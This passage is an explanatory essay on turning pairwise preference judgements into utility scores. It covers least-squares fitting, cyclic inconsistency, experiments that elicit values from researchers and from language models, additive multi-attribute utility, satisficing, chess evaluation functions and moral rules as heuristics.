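If Ruth can say how strongly she prefers one flat to another, we don't need her to waver. Each answer gives a target for the gap between two scores, and we choose the scores that miss the targets by as little as possible. The usual method is *least squares*, which minimises

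Σ w_AB × (s_A − s_B − y_AB)²

where the sum runs over all the pairs she compared, *y*_AB is how much better she said A was than B, and *w*_AB is how much weight we give to that answer.

Armstrong adopted a rule of this kind for combining partial preferences after a simpler rule failed. For each comparison, the simpler rule added half a point to the preferred item's score and subtracted half a point from the other's. Suppose Ruth prefers flat A to B and C, and flat B to C, D and E, each with strength 1. A wins two comparisons and loses none, so it scores 1. B wins three and loses one, so it also scores 1, although she prefers A to B. If she then says she prefers B to a sixth flat, B moves ahead of A.

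Armstrong calls the total squared miss the *energy* of a set of scores, as if each preference were a spring that pulls two items towards a certain distance apart. Consider only A, B and C. The first two answers put A above B by 1 and B above C by 1, which together make A better than C by 2. But Ruth said that A was better than C by only 1. Since the first two answers have the same strength, their fitted gaps will be equal. If we call each of them *x*, the energy is

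2(x − 1)² + (2x − 1)²

This is lowest when *x* = 2/3, so the fitted gap between A and C is 4/3. Adding the third answer reduces that gap from 2 to 4/3, whereas under the simpler rule it would increase it from 1 to 2. Flats D and E are each exactly 1 below B, because no other answer affects them.

Armstrong uses the strength of a preference both as the target for the gap and as the weight given to a miss. He thinks that people with a weak preference usually don't mind much if it is overridden. But if Ruth is certain that one flat is slightly better than another, the target should be small and the weight large.

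If Ruth compares flats only with flats and jobs only with jobs, her answers won't determine where any flat stands relative to any job, however many we collect. Armstrong puts them on one scale by giving each unconnected group the same average score. This treats the average flat as exactly as good as the average job, although nothing in Ruth's answers implies that.

### The consistent part and the cyclic part

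The fitted scores for A, B and C don't reproduce Ruth's answers exactly. The table shows the discrepancy that remains when we follow her comparisons from A to B, B to C, and C back to A.

| Comparison | Ruth's answer | Difference between fitted scores | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| C over A | −1 | −4/3 | 1/3 |

The last column describes someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by one third. No set of scores can represent any of this, because the differences between scores always add up to zero around a cycle. Jiang and colleagues use the *Hodge decomposition* theorem to show that any set of stated differences splits in exactly one way into a consistent part, which comes from scores, and a cyclic part. Least squares finds the consistent part. The sums of squares of the two parts add up to the sum of squares of the original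 differences. For Ruth, that is 8/3 + 1/3 = 3, so the cyclic part makes up one ninth of her answers by this measure.

Jiang and colleagues treat the size of the cyclic part as a "certificate of reliability" for the scores. When it is small, the scores summarise the answers well. Suppose instead that Ruth had preferred C to A by 1, while still preferring A to B and B to C. Her answers would be entirely cyclic, and the fitted scores would all be equal. Looking only at the scores, we would think she was indifferent among the three flats, although she has a definite preference within each pair.

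Another rule is to choose the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. In a circle of three, this means keeping two of Ruth's preferences and dropping the other, but the rule doesn't determine which to drop. Finding the best ranking also becomes impractical with many items, whereas least squares remains easy.

If most of the inconsistency comes from circles of three similar items, the broad ranking can still be reliable. Jiang and colleagues imagine many gourmets who can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Longer circles, in which no three items were all compared with each other, can make even the broad ranking doubtful.

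A circle in someone's preferences may reflect what they care about, though people often assume it is a mistake. Suppose the flats rank A, B, C for rent, B, C, A for size, and C, A, B for distance from work. If Ruth prefers whichever flat ranks higher on two of the three criteria, she will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. She can remove the circle only by deciding how much each criterion matters, not by thinking harder about each pair.

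A small cyclic part is reassuring only if the comparisons could have conflicted. If someone compares ten flats in a chain, each with the next, they give nine answers, and some set of scores will match all nine exactly, however careless the answers were. The tree that researchers used to value Open Philanthropy's grants has the same limitation, because only one path of comparisons connects any two grants.

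### Six researchers and 15 documents

Nuño Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, tested whether people could make such comparisons across very different items. He asked six researchers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, to value 15 documents. The documents ranged from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's "A Mathematical Theory of Communication", which founded information theory. Each researcher spent one to two hours in an app comparing two documents at a time and estimating how many times as valuable one was as the other.

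Ratios make sense only on a scale with a meaningful zero, which von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities lack. It makes sense to call one document twice as valuable as another if zero means that a document made no difference. However, Sempere hadn't specified what "value" meant, and some participants were confused.

The researchers ranked the documents fairly similarly. One exception was that Linch Zhang ranked one of his own posts higher than others did, although he ranked another of his pieces relatively low. The researchers disagreed far more about the ratios between the documents' values. The document Fin Moorhouse valued most was worth about 10^5.1 (roughly 126,000) times as much as the one he valued least. For Gavin Leech, the ratio was 10^12.6, or about four trillion. The average range was 7.6 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

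Leech defended such wide ranges in the comments. He reasoned that a short wiki entry had 100,000 times fewer readers than the book *Superintelligence*, addressed an issue over 1,000 times less important and made 1,000 times fewer new points, which comes to 11 orders of magnitude. The three factors are rough guesses, and an error in any of them changes the result by the same factor. Zhang thought he had little intuition for the question because the value of research often depends on whether it leads to a few specific events, such as one funder making a better decision. If he is right, much of the disagreement may have come from prediction errors rather than different views about what was worth achieving.

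Individual researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin judged document M to be twice as valuable as L, L 100 times as valuable as K, and K twice as valuable as J. These answers imply that M is 400 times as valuable as J, but he said 33 when he compared them directly. Leech was generally consistent because he was trying to be, but two ways of calculating the ratio between one pair of documents from his answers gave 10 and 50,000. The app chose its questions in a way that prevented circular rankings but not conflicting ratios.

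### How the fitting rule changes the answer

To combine a researcher's answers, Sempere followed every steadily rising or falling route from a document to a reference document, multiplied the ratios along each route and took the geometric mean of the products. Yagudin's four comparisons alone give two routes from M to J, with products of 400 and 33, and the geometric mean is √(400 × 33), or about 115.

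A commenter, Ryan Carey, suggested placing the documents on a logarithmic scale and using least squares instead. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so the method for Ruth's flats applies. Yagudin's two routes differ by a factor of 400/33, or about 12.1. Least squares spreads this discrepancy equally over the four answers, changing each by a factor of 12.1^(1/4), or about 1.87. The three ratios in the chain shrink to 1.07, 53.6 and 1.07, and the direct ratio grows from 33 to 62. Both routes now make M about 62 times as valuable as J.

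The results differ because Sempere's rule gives a chain of three answers the same weight as one direct answer. If all four answers are equally unreliable, the chain should get only a third of the direct answer's weight, because errors accumulate along it. But the answers may not be equally unreliable, since it is probably easier to judge that one document is twice as valuable as another than that it is 100 times as valuable. If Yagudin's two small ratios were exactly right and his two large ones equally doubtful, the best estimate would be 115 after all.

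Jiang and colleagues also consider minimising the sum of the absolute misses instead of their squares, so that a few outlying answers have less influence. On these four comparisons, every value from 33 to 400 gives the same minimum sum.

Moss supplied a statistical model for experiments of this kind. In its simplest form, the logarithm of each stated ratio is the true difference plus a random error:

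log(stated ratio of M to J) = log(value of M) − log(value of J) + error

If the errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution, least squares gives the most probable answers' values, and the leftovers show how large the errors are. For Yagudin's four comparisons, the typical error comes out at a factor of about 3.5. The estimate of 62 then has a standard error of a factor of about three, which easily covers 115. One circle is far too little evidence to estimate an error well, but even this crude calculation shows that neither number deserves to be taken as exact. (Choosing the document with the highest score would add a further error.)

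Sempere had hoped to average the researchers' answers into a trusted standard for valuing research. Averaging helps when each person knows something and their errors are unrelated. After seeing the results, he thought "garbage in, garbage out" might be an equally good description, though he noted that participants would probably have been more consistent with more time.

### Storing ratios instead of scores

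Ozzie Gooen, one of the six researchers, later argued that reducing each item to a single score discards information. Suppose that $1 is worth between 0.001 and 100 minutes of healthy life, depending on the person, and $5 is worth between 0.005 and 500. If we treat these ranges as independent, $1 seems to have more than a one-in-three chance of being worth more than $5. That is absurd, because whatever makes $1 valuable to someone also makes $5 valuable to them.

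Gooen's alternative is a *relative value function*, a computer program that takes any two items and returns a range for the ratio between their values. In his example, $5 is worth 4.8 to 5 times as much as $1, and a 0.005% chance of death is 4.9 to 5 times as bad as a 0.001% chance. The rate for converting a small risk of death into dollars may be anywhere from 10 to 100,000. The program can therefore return a narrow range when it compares two sums of money or two risks, and a very wide one when it compares money with risk. Two people who disagree about whether to fund work on climate change or on nuclear war could still agree on most estimates of individual climate projects.

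This takes work, since somebody has to write the program. A single ratio also fails when a value might be zero or negative. For example, two people may agree that one project has twice the effect of another, while one thinks both projects are beneficial and the other thinks both are harmful. Gooen's remedy is to store the two values together instead of only their ratio.

Ratios calculated from the same underlying quantities can't contradict one another, so the program would avoid Yagudin's conflict between 33 and 400. But he would still have to decide which of his judgements to enter, and nobody could tell from the results that he had been unsure.

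### Fitting scores to language models' choices

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can answer thousands of comparisons. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used Thurstone's model to test whether these systems have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer.

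The most capable models were the most consistent. Tossing a coin for each comparison among three outcomes produces a circle a quarter of the time, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. Fitted scores also predicted the choices of more capable models better. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in the models, including some that nobody intended. They calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

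That figure depends on an extra step. For each nationality, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve relating the score *U* to the number of lives *N*:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Suppose two nationalities have the same *a*, but the first has a *b* that is higher by *g*. Then one life of the first nationality has the same score as e^(g/a) lives of the second. If *g* is 0.2 and *a* is 1, the exchange rate is 1.2 to one. If *a* is only 0.1, the rate is 7.4 to one. So a model can have an enormous exchange rate without a strong preference for anyone if its scores barely change with the number of lives, much as people barely responded to the number of drowning birds. One of the paper's rates between individuals is 6.4 × 10²¹.

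Requiring a choice between two options can also make a slight preference look large. A model that leans very slightly towards one option may pick it every time, and Thurstone's model will then fit a large gap in utility, as it would with Ruth's £1 difference in rent. An indifferent model that always answers "A" doesn't cause this problem, because each option gets 50% of its choices when the question is asked in both orders. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), a model ranked some countries' lives above others on a rating scale without a neutral midpoint, but rated the same countries more uniformly on a scale with one. The 24 models in *Mind the Gap* (2026) answered "equal preference" or "depends" in between 48% and 100% of cases when asked for their preferences. "Depends" doesn't support a ranking, though it isn't the same as indifference.

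The wording also made it unclear what the models were comparing. The question described each option as an observation about the state of the world, so a model might have considered what that observation implied as well as the lives themselves. After a critic reworded the question, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. One of the paper's authors replied that letting a model reason before answering also brought the exchange rates much closer to one, and agreed that the models have no single utility function.

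Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, measured how much context matters. They had five models choose among 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script. The overall ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of this variation is noise, since the largest of five estimates will exceed the smallest even if nothing real has changed. Still, paraphrasing and random variation had much smaller effects in a companion experiment on countries. The pattern resembles the gourmets' tastes, in that the models reliably ranked saving a life above receiving money but did not reliably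 rank one region's lives above another's.

### Why a good fit isn't enough

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted scores to the choices of seven models. The scores correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. To test whether the scores mattered beyond these choices, they asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome with either a high or a low score for that model.

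Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the entry written for the high-scoring outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since entries written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. They also responded to the prize, writing worse entries when winning would fund something plainly harmful. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, then, the scores described one kind of choice very well but predicted almost nothing about effort. Other kinds of choice may be more informative. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) finds that preferences inferred from models' decisions under uncertainty predict their later actions substantially better than the preferences they state.

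A good fit means that someone's answers agree with one another. It can't show that they are right, because an error that affects every answer in the same way doesn't show up in the cyclic part. If Moorhouse had been perfectly consistent, we could stretch all his distances on the logarithmic scale until his range was as wide as Leech's, and his answers would still fit together perfectly. But if one document is a million times as valuable as another, at most one of the two versions, original or stretched, can be correct. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's participants similarly priced an unpleasant noise consistently, but from an arbitrary starting point.

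The distinction matters most when one party answers on behalf of another. Some developers ask a language model to read a person's description of what they want and then make comparisons on that person's behalf. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) proposes a test of whether such answers fit a single utility function, but warns that passing it "does not establish human fidelity". The model could be consistently wrong about the person, and finding out requires asking them.

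A stricter test of fitted scores is whether they predict choices involving gambles. Ruth's scores put flat B exactly halfway between A and C. If they are also her utilities, she should be indifferent between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. Mazeika and colleagues tested language models this way by adding gambles to the list of outcomes. In more capable models, the scores of gambles were closer to the average scores of their prizes. Passing this test is better evidence than agreement with more comparisons that the distances between scores reflect the chooser's preferences. But Ruth's scores could pass it before she had spent a night in any of the flats, and she could then discover that the street outside flat A keeps her awake.

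## Replacing outcomes with proxies and evaluation functions

Ruth's fitted scores cover only the flats she has compared. To score a new flat, she needs either to make new comparisons or to calculate the score from features such as rent, size and distance from work. Some features also serve as *proxies*, observable things she uses in place of a value they usually accompany. For example, she can't observe in advance how happy she would be in a flat, but she can time the journey to work.

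Scoring features makes an outcome easier to evaluate, but Ruth still has to follow each option to its outcome. She can avoid much of that work by stopping at an intermediate situation and applying an *evaluation function*, a quick rule for scoring how promising that situation is.

### Adding up features

The simplest way to combine features is to add them:

U = Σ kᵢ × uᵢ(xᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the level of feature *i*, such as a rent of £900 a month. The function *u*ᵢ scores that level from 0 for the worst available to 1 for the best, and *k*ᵢ is the feature's weight. The weights add up to 1. If Ruth gives rent a weight of 0.5, distance 0.3 and size 0.2, a flat that scores 0.6 on rent, 0.9 on distance and 0.3 on size has a utility of (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.63. Decision theorists call this weighted sum an additive *multi-attribute utility function*.

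According to the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a feature's weight is the rise in utility when we change that feature from its worst level to its best and keep the others fixed. Ruth could measure the weight of rent with a standard gamble, by imagining a flat with the lowest rent, the longest journey and the smallest rooms. If this flat is as good to her as an even chance of the best or worst possible flat, rent has a weight of 0.5. The weight depends on the range of rents on offer. If the lowest and highest rents were only £20 apart, rent would deserve a tiny weight, even if Ruth is careful with money.

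Addition works only if the features are suitably independent. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the conditions in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a standard work. For choices between sure outcomes, the usual condition is mutual preferential independence, which means that the trade-offs among any group of features don't depend on the levels of the others (*Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence*, 2015). If Ruth would pay £50 more for a journey ten minutes shorter, she must be willing to pay it whether the flat is large or small. A sum of scores can then rank the flats correctly.

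Gambles require a stronger condition, *additive independence*. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 1995) explains that the agent must care only about how likely each feature is, not which features occur together, and gives an example with health and wealth where this fails. The table shows the example's utilities and the additive scores that best fit them by least squares.

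| Outcome | Utility | Closest additive score |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and wealthy | 5 | 4.5 |
| Healthy only | 2 | 2.5 |
| Wealthy only | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.5 |

The additive scores rank the four outcomes correctly, so an agent using them would always choose correctly between sure outcomes. But suppose the agent can have either health without wealth for certain, or an even chance of both or neither. The gamble has an expected utility of 2.5, and the sure outcome has a utility of 2. The additive scores are 2 for the gamble and 2.5 for the sure outcome, so an agent using them would choose the wrong option. Adding fails here because wealth raises a healthy person's utility by 3 but a sick person's by only 1.

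Features that are worth more together than the sum of their separate values are *complements*. A flight and a hotel room for the same day are an extreme case, since neither is much use alone. *Substitutes* are worth less together than that sum, like two outings on the same day for someone who would enjoy only one.

One remedy is to add a term for each pair that interacts. Let *H* be 1 if the agent has health and 0 otherwise, and define *W* the same way for wealth. The formula 2*H* + *W* + 2*HW* then gives all four utilities exactly. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* derives general formulas that include addition as a special case. Engel and Wellman (2008) describe functions that add up scores for overlapping groups of features. For example, Ruth could score rent by itself and give a joint score to interesting work and having friends nearby.

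*Defeasible Decisions* (Loui) suggests adding the contributions of an outcome's features by default and recording the exceptions. If smoking contributes −20 and cancer −50, their sum is −70, but someone who judges the combination to be −60 can record that instead. The list of features may also be incomplete. Loui imagines renting an Alfa Romeo when there is a 40% chance that his department will pay. Considering only the expense and the pleasure of driving, he assigns a utility of 10 if it pays and −1 if it doesn't. The average is 3.4, which is higher than the economy car's utility of 2. When he also considers how his department chairman would react, the utilities fall to 8 and −4 and the average to 0.8, so he should rent the economy car.

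### How much the weights matter

Finding exact weights may be unnecessary work. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) compared several ways of combining features to predict a measurable outcome. *Fitted* weights were those whose predictions best matched known cases. Random weights were chosen at random except for their direction, so a higher test score, for example, always counted in a student's favour. The table gives the correlations between the predictions and the results.

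| What they predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
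| Values of ellipses under an artificial formula | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not given |

Equal weights did better than fitted weights in three of the four rows that allow the comparison, although two of those rows concern the same 90 students. Fitted weights do badly when there are few cases because they fit chance patterns in the sample. Dawes reports that they need 15 or 20 cases per feature before they predict new cases better than equal weights do. The Illinois study had nine students per feature. The psychiatric study had 78 patients per feature (861 patients and 11 features), and fitted weights clearly did better there.

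*Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026) states the general principle that equal weights can outperform estimated ones when the error in estimating the weights exceeds the real differences in importance. It adds that this doesn't show that linear models do better in unfamiliar conditions. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) describes a compromise of fitting the weights but pulling them towards equality.

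Moderately wrong weights may also make little difference to a ranking. Suppose one person scores flats by *X* + 2*Y* and another by 2*X* + *Y*, where *X* and *Y* are two features with the same spread. If the correlation between the features is *r*, the correlation between the two people's scores is

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

This is 0.80 when the features are unrelated and about 0.93 when *r* is 0.5. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* calls this insensitivity to weights the *flat maximum effect*, and shows that the weights make little difference when all the features are highly correlated.

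But when *r* is −0.5, the correlation between the scores falls to 0.5, and when *r* is −0.8 it falls to zero. Ruth could easily face a negative *r*. Once she has ruled out every flat that is worse than some other flat in all respects, the cheap ones that remain will tend to be small or remote, so her weights will matter a great deal.

The ellipse experiment shows that a sum can sometimes work well even when features interact. Experimenters gave each ellipse a number for its size, shape and greyness, multiplied these numbers in pairs and added the products. An equally weighted sum of the three numbers still had a correlation of 0.97 with this total. Dawes explains that linear models work well when increasing a feature always moves the outcome in the same direction, whatever the levels of the others.

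People still have to choose the features and decide whether a higher or lower value of each is better. Dawes argues that experts are good at this but bad at combining what they notice. In one study, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a fitted combination of the features they had coded did. The features must also be on comparable scales. Adding a student's raw test score of 750 to a grade average of 3.3 would make the grades almost irrelevant.

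In all this evidence, researchers could measure the quantity being predicted and compare it with the predictions. The quantity closest to a utility was happiness, in a study where people from 27 couples recorded how often they made love and how often they argued. The rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguing correlated at 0.40 with their reported happiness, although neither rate was a significant predictor alone. Most utilities have no comparable measurement, so nobody can check whether equal weights are close to the right ones. A proxy can also fail when people pursue it directly. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives student ratings as a proxy for a teacher's effectiveness, and a teacher could raise those ratings without teaching better.

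Equal weights can still help people who disagree to reach a decision. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and critics argued that the proposed one caused worse injuries. Policymakers told Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman that they cared about stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman made them equal and found a bullet that the city adopted. This bullet beat the old one on all three criteria, so that comparison didn't depend on the weights. But the risks of serious injury and harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights in effect counted one property twice. Combining those risks into a single criterion would have given stopping power half the total weight instead of a third.

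### Satisfactory outcomes and separate objectives

The economist Herbert Simon proposed a much cruder score in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). An outcome gets 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it isn't. The boundary is the person's *aspiration level*. The person looks for satisfactory outcomes, and then for an option that can lead only to those. Simon later called choosing this way *satisficing*.

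Simon's example is someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. He argues that treating $16,000 and $25,000 as equally good can be rational, because the seller may receive one offer at a time and have to accept or reject it before seeing the next. The seller then needs the score only to decide when to stop. Simon also notes that a function with two values may be a reasonable approximation when extra money adds less and less utility.

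In a simple case, we can calculate the best aspiration level. Suppose every offer is equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, waiting for another costs $200, and the seller can wait indefinitely but can't return to an earlier offer. If *a* is the lowest acceptable price, the expected gain from one more offer is (20,000 − *a*)² / 20,000. The best *a* makes this gain equal to the cost of waiting, which gives *a* = $18,000. If waiting costs $800, the best *a* falls to $16,000. Once the seller knows the best *a*, they only need to check whether each offer reaches it, so they don't need a finer scale of utilities.

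Simon thought that chess players used a similar shortcut when they looked for clearly won positions. In two positions he examined, eight moves by each player would produce about 10²⁴ sequences, but this kind of search left him fewer than 100 to consider.

Satisficing is less reliable when every option carries some risk of an unsatisfactory outcome. If Ruth regards the hospital as satisfactory, it scores 1, and joining the firm, with its 60% chance of thriving, scores 0.6. If she raises her aspirations slightly, the hospital scores 0 and the firm scores higher. The failed firm and serious illness also both score 0, although she would find illness much worse. These problems disappear if she can find an option with no unsatisfactory outcomes, but Simon's procedure doesn't guarantee that one exists.

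Simon also considered keeping objectives separate instead of combining them. Each outcome then has a list of scores, one for each objective or member of a group. We can reject an option if another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The remaining options form the *Pareto frontier*. In Denver, the frontier contained only eight bullets, and the bullet with the highest weighted score would have been one of them under any set of positive weights.

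This avoids ranking pairs that the person can't rank, but it eliminates few options when there are many objectives. If ten features are unrelated and there are no ties, the chance that one flat beats another on all ten is 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Someone then has to choose among the remaining options in another way.

### Scoring a position before the game ends

The features so far have described final outcomes, but Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) used features to score positions in the middle of a game. With perfect play, each position is a win, a draw or a loss for White, so an exact evaluation function needs only the values 1, 0 and −1. Some games, such as Nim, have a simple formula for this function, but nobody knows one for chess, and calculating every possible continuation is impractical. A typical position allows about 30 moves, so one move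 by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives roughly 10¹²⁰. A machine that examined a million games per second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

Shannon therefore offered a rough formula. Each item in brackets is White's number minus Black's:

f = 200(kings) + 9(queens) + 5(rooks) + 3(bishops and knights) + (pawns) − 0.5(weak pawns) + 0.1(legal moves)

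This is an additive function with rough weights, and Shannon described the last two as his own estimates. The king has a weight of 200 so that its loss outweighs everything else. The formula summarises principles that players learned from experience, such as the advantage of having more freedom to move, and any of those principles can fail in a particular position. (Moral rules may summarise experience in a similar way.)

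Shannon wanted his chess evaluation function to have many values, even though the exact one has only three (win, draw and loss). A perfect player would be certain to win with either an extra queen or a decisive extra pawn, but a player who makes mistakes would win much more easily with the queen.

The machine scores the positions that its own moves and the opponent's replies lead to, and assumes that the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest score. In Shannon's example, White has three moves, and Black's best replies to them lead to scores of 1, −7 and −6, so White should choose the first. This rule is called *minimax* because White maximises the minimum score that Black can force.

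The formula is reliable only in quiet positions. If White captures Black's queen and Black can immediately take White's queen in return, a machine that stops after the first capture will score White as nine points ahead. Shannon proposed following exchanges until the position settles and only then applying the formula. Ruth would make a similar mistake if she judged the software job by how she would probably feel in the first week, while she was still unpacking and learning everyone's name.

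### The value beyond the horizon

Many decisions bring payoffs along the way instead of a single result at the end. We can then add up the payoffs as far as some horizon, *h*, and estimate the value of the rest:

V ≈ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γʰrₕ + γʰ⁺¹ × V̂(s)

Here *r*ₜ is the expected payoff at step *t*, *s* is the situation just after the horizon, and V̂ is its estimated value. The discount factor, γ, is how much each step counts compared with the one before. A factor of 0.95 could represent a 5% chance at each step that the process ends.

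With equal payoffs of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the total is 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20. The share that lies beyond step 20 is 0.95²¹, or 34%, because there are 21 payoffs from step 0 to step 20. An error of 30% in V̂ therefore changes the total by about 10%. To get the share beyond the horizon below 5%, we would have to predict payoffs through step 58. With a discount factor of 0.99, 81% still lies beyond step 20. Predicting the first few payoffs accurately therefore can't make up for a bad estimate of the rest. When comparing two options, however, an error that affects both estimates equally cancels out.

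Loui points out that looking further ahead can improve an evaluation, and so can considering more features of the situation already reached. Both take time. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, note that a chess program might always find the right move but take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Working out the best amount of calculation for each decision also takes computation. They propose looking for the program that performs best on the available machine in the situations it will face, a standard called *bounded optimality*. By that standard, a rough evaluation function can be part of the best program even though it sometimes leads to a bad move.

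### Learned values and simulated ones

An agent can also learn V̂ from experience. In *model-free* learning, it keeps a value for each situation and adjusts it after seeing what happens next, without predicting the consequences step by step. A common rule, *temporal-difference learning*, is

new value = old value + α × (payoff + γ × value of next situation − old value)

where α is the learning rate. *Model-based* learning instead builds up a picture of what leads to what, and simulates the consequences when the agent has to decide.

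Suppose Ruth has learned to value the early bus at 10 because it gives her time for breakfast with colleagues, and then the canteen stops serving breakfast. If she simulates the morning, the value drops to 0 as soon as she hears the news. If she relies on the learned value, with a learning rate of 0.2, it falls to 8 after one morning without breakfast and 6.4 after two, and is still about 1.1 after ten. But if she wrongly believes the change is temporary, she may go on predicting breakfast when she simulates the morning, while the learned value falls whatever she believes.

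Psychologists use changes like this to distinguish the two. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made some of them ill after they ate the pellets away from the lever. Those rats later pressed less, even though illness had never followed pressing, so they seem to have used knowledge of what the lever produced. Adams found in 1982 that rats with much more training kept pressing, as they would if they relied on learned values. This effect of long training may not carry over easily to people, since Sanne de Wit and colleagues failed to produce it in five experiments reported in 2018.

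Learned values are most reliable in situations that recur often and stay much the same. Ruth has worked hundreds of shifts at the hospital, so her feeling about another year there may reflect a lot of experience. She has never worked at the software firm, so she has to simulate working there. She can also combine the methods by simulating the first few months of a choice and using a learned value for the situation it leads to, if that situation resembles ones she knows.

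### When looking further ahead makes choices worse

Starting in 1979, the computer scientist Dana Nau showed that in some games, an agent with an imperfect evaluation function chooses worse moves as it searches deeper, until the search reaches the end of the game. He called this *pathology*. In one such game, each square of a board is randomly marked as a win for one player or the other. The players take turns dividing the board in half and discarding one half, until one square remains and decides the winner.

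A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose White has just moved, Black has ten possible replies, and the evaluation function has a 10% chance of misjudging each position, independently of the others. If White is winning after every reply, scoring the current position gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Looking one reply ahead gives the wrong answer if the function misjudges any of the ten resulting positions, because minimax assumes Black will choose that one. The chance of this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

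Looking ahead is much better if exactly one of Black's replies beats White. It misses the danger only when the function misjudges that reply and gets the other nine right, which happens about 3.9% of the time. If every position has either one such reply or none, looking ahead does more harm than good when more than one position in ten has none.

Looking ahead does worse here mainly because the errors are independent. If the function either misjudged all ten replies or judged them all correctly, looking ahead would be wrong only 10% of the time, as before. Nau found that the pathology disappeared in a version of the board game where neighbouring positions had similar values. In chess too, a strong position usually leads to other strong positions, and captures or checkmates often decide the game within a few moves. In 1982, Ken Thompson had versions of his chess program Belle play each other,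 and the versions that searched deeper won most of the games.

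## Moral rules as approximations

Chess players follow principles such as "control the centre" because they can't calculate every continuation, and people may follow moral rules for a similar reason. Someone who keeps a promise rarely estimates the value of the outcomes first. If only good outcomes ultimately matter, "keep your promises" and "don't lie" are approximations that let people choose an act without scoring its outcomes.

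Many philosophers reject that condition. In *Is Deontology a Heuristic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguishes *consequentialists*, who believe an act's rightness depends on its consequences, from *deontologists*, who believe some acts are wrong even if they have good consequences. (Utilitarians are consequentialists who count only well-being.) For a deontologist, the rule against lying may not approximate anything.

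### Judging acts and choosing them

In 1971 the philosopher Eugene Bales distinguished two ways to treat act consequentialism, the view that an act is right if no alternative would have better consequences. It can be a *criterion of rightness*, which states what makes an act right, or a *decision procedure*, which is a way of choosing what to do. Someone can accept the criterion without choosing acts by calculating their consequences. In an example from Edge, a website of scientific essays, a pedestrian is in the path of a car. A bystander who needs half a minute to work out that pulling the pedestrian clear would be best will be too late to do it.

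In 1981, R. M. Hare divided moral thinking into a critical level, at which we select moral principles, and an intuitive level, at which we apply them. An imaginary archangel with unlimited powers of thought would need only the critical level, while someone incapable of critical thought should rely on intuition alone. Hare placed humans between the two and treated how they should divide their thinking as a question for psychologists. In 1984, Peter Railton described a "sophisticated consequentialist" who often acts from love or habit without thinking about the general good, but who would change those habits if they learned that living differently would do more good.

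The criterion can also allow for ignorance. *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)* contrasts objective consequentialism, on which people should do what actually promotes the most value, with subjective consequentialism, on which they should do what they believe or expect will promote the most. If Ruth joined a software firm with excellent prospects and it then failed, her choice may have been wrong by the objective criterion but right by the subjective one. But even the subjective criterion isn't a decision procedure, because working out what to expect can take more time than she has.

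### When to reconsider a maxim

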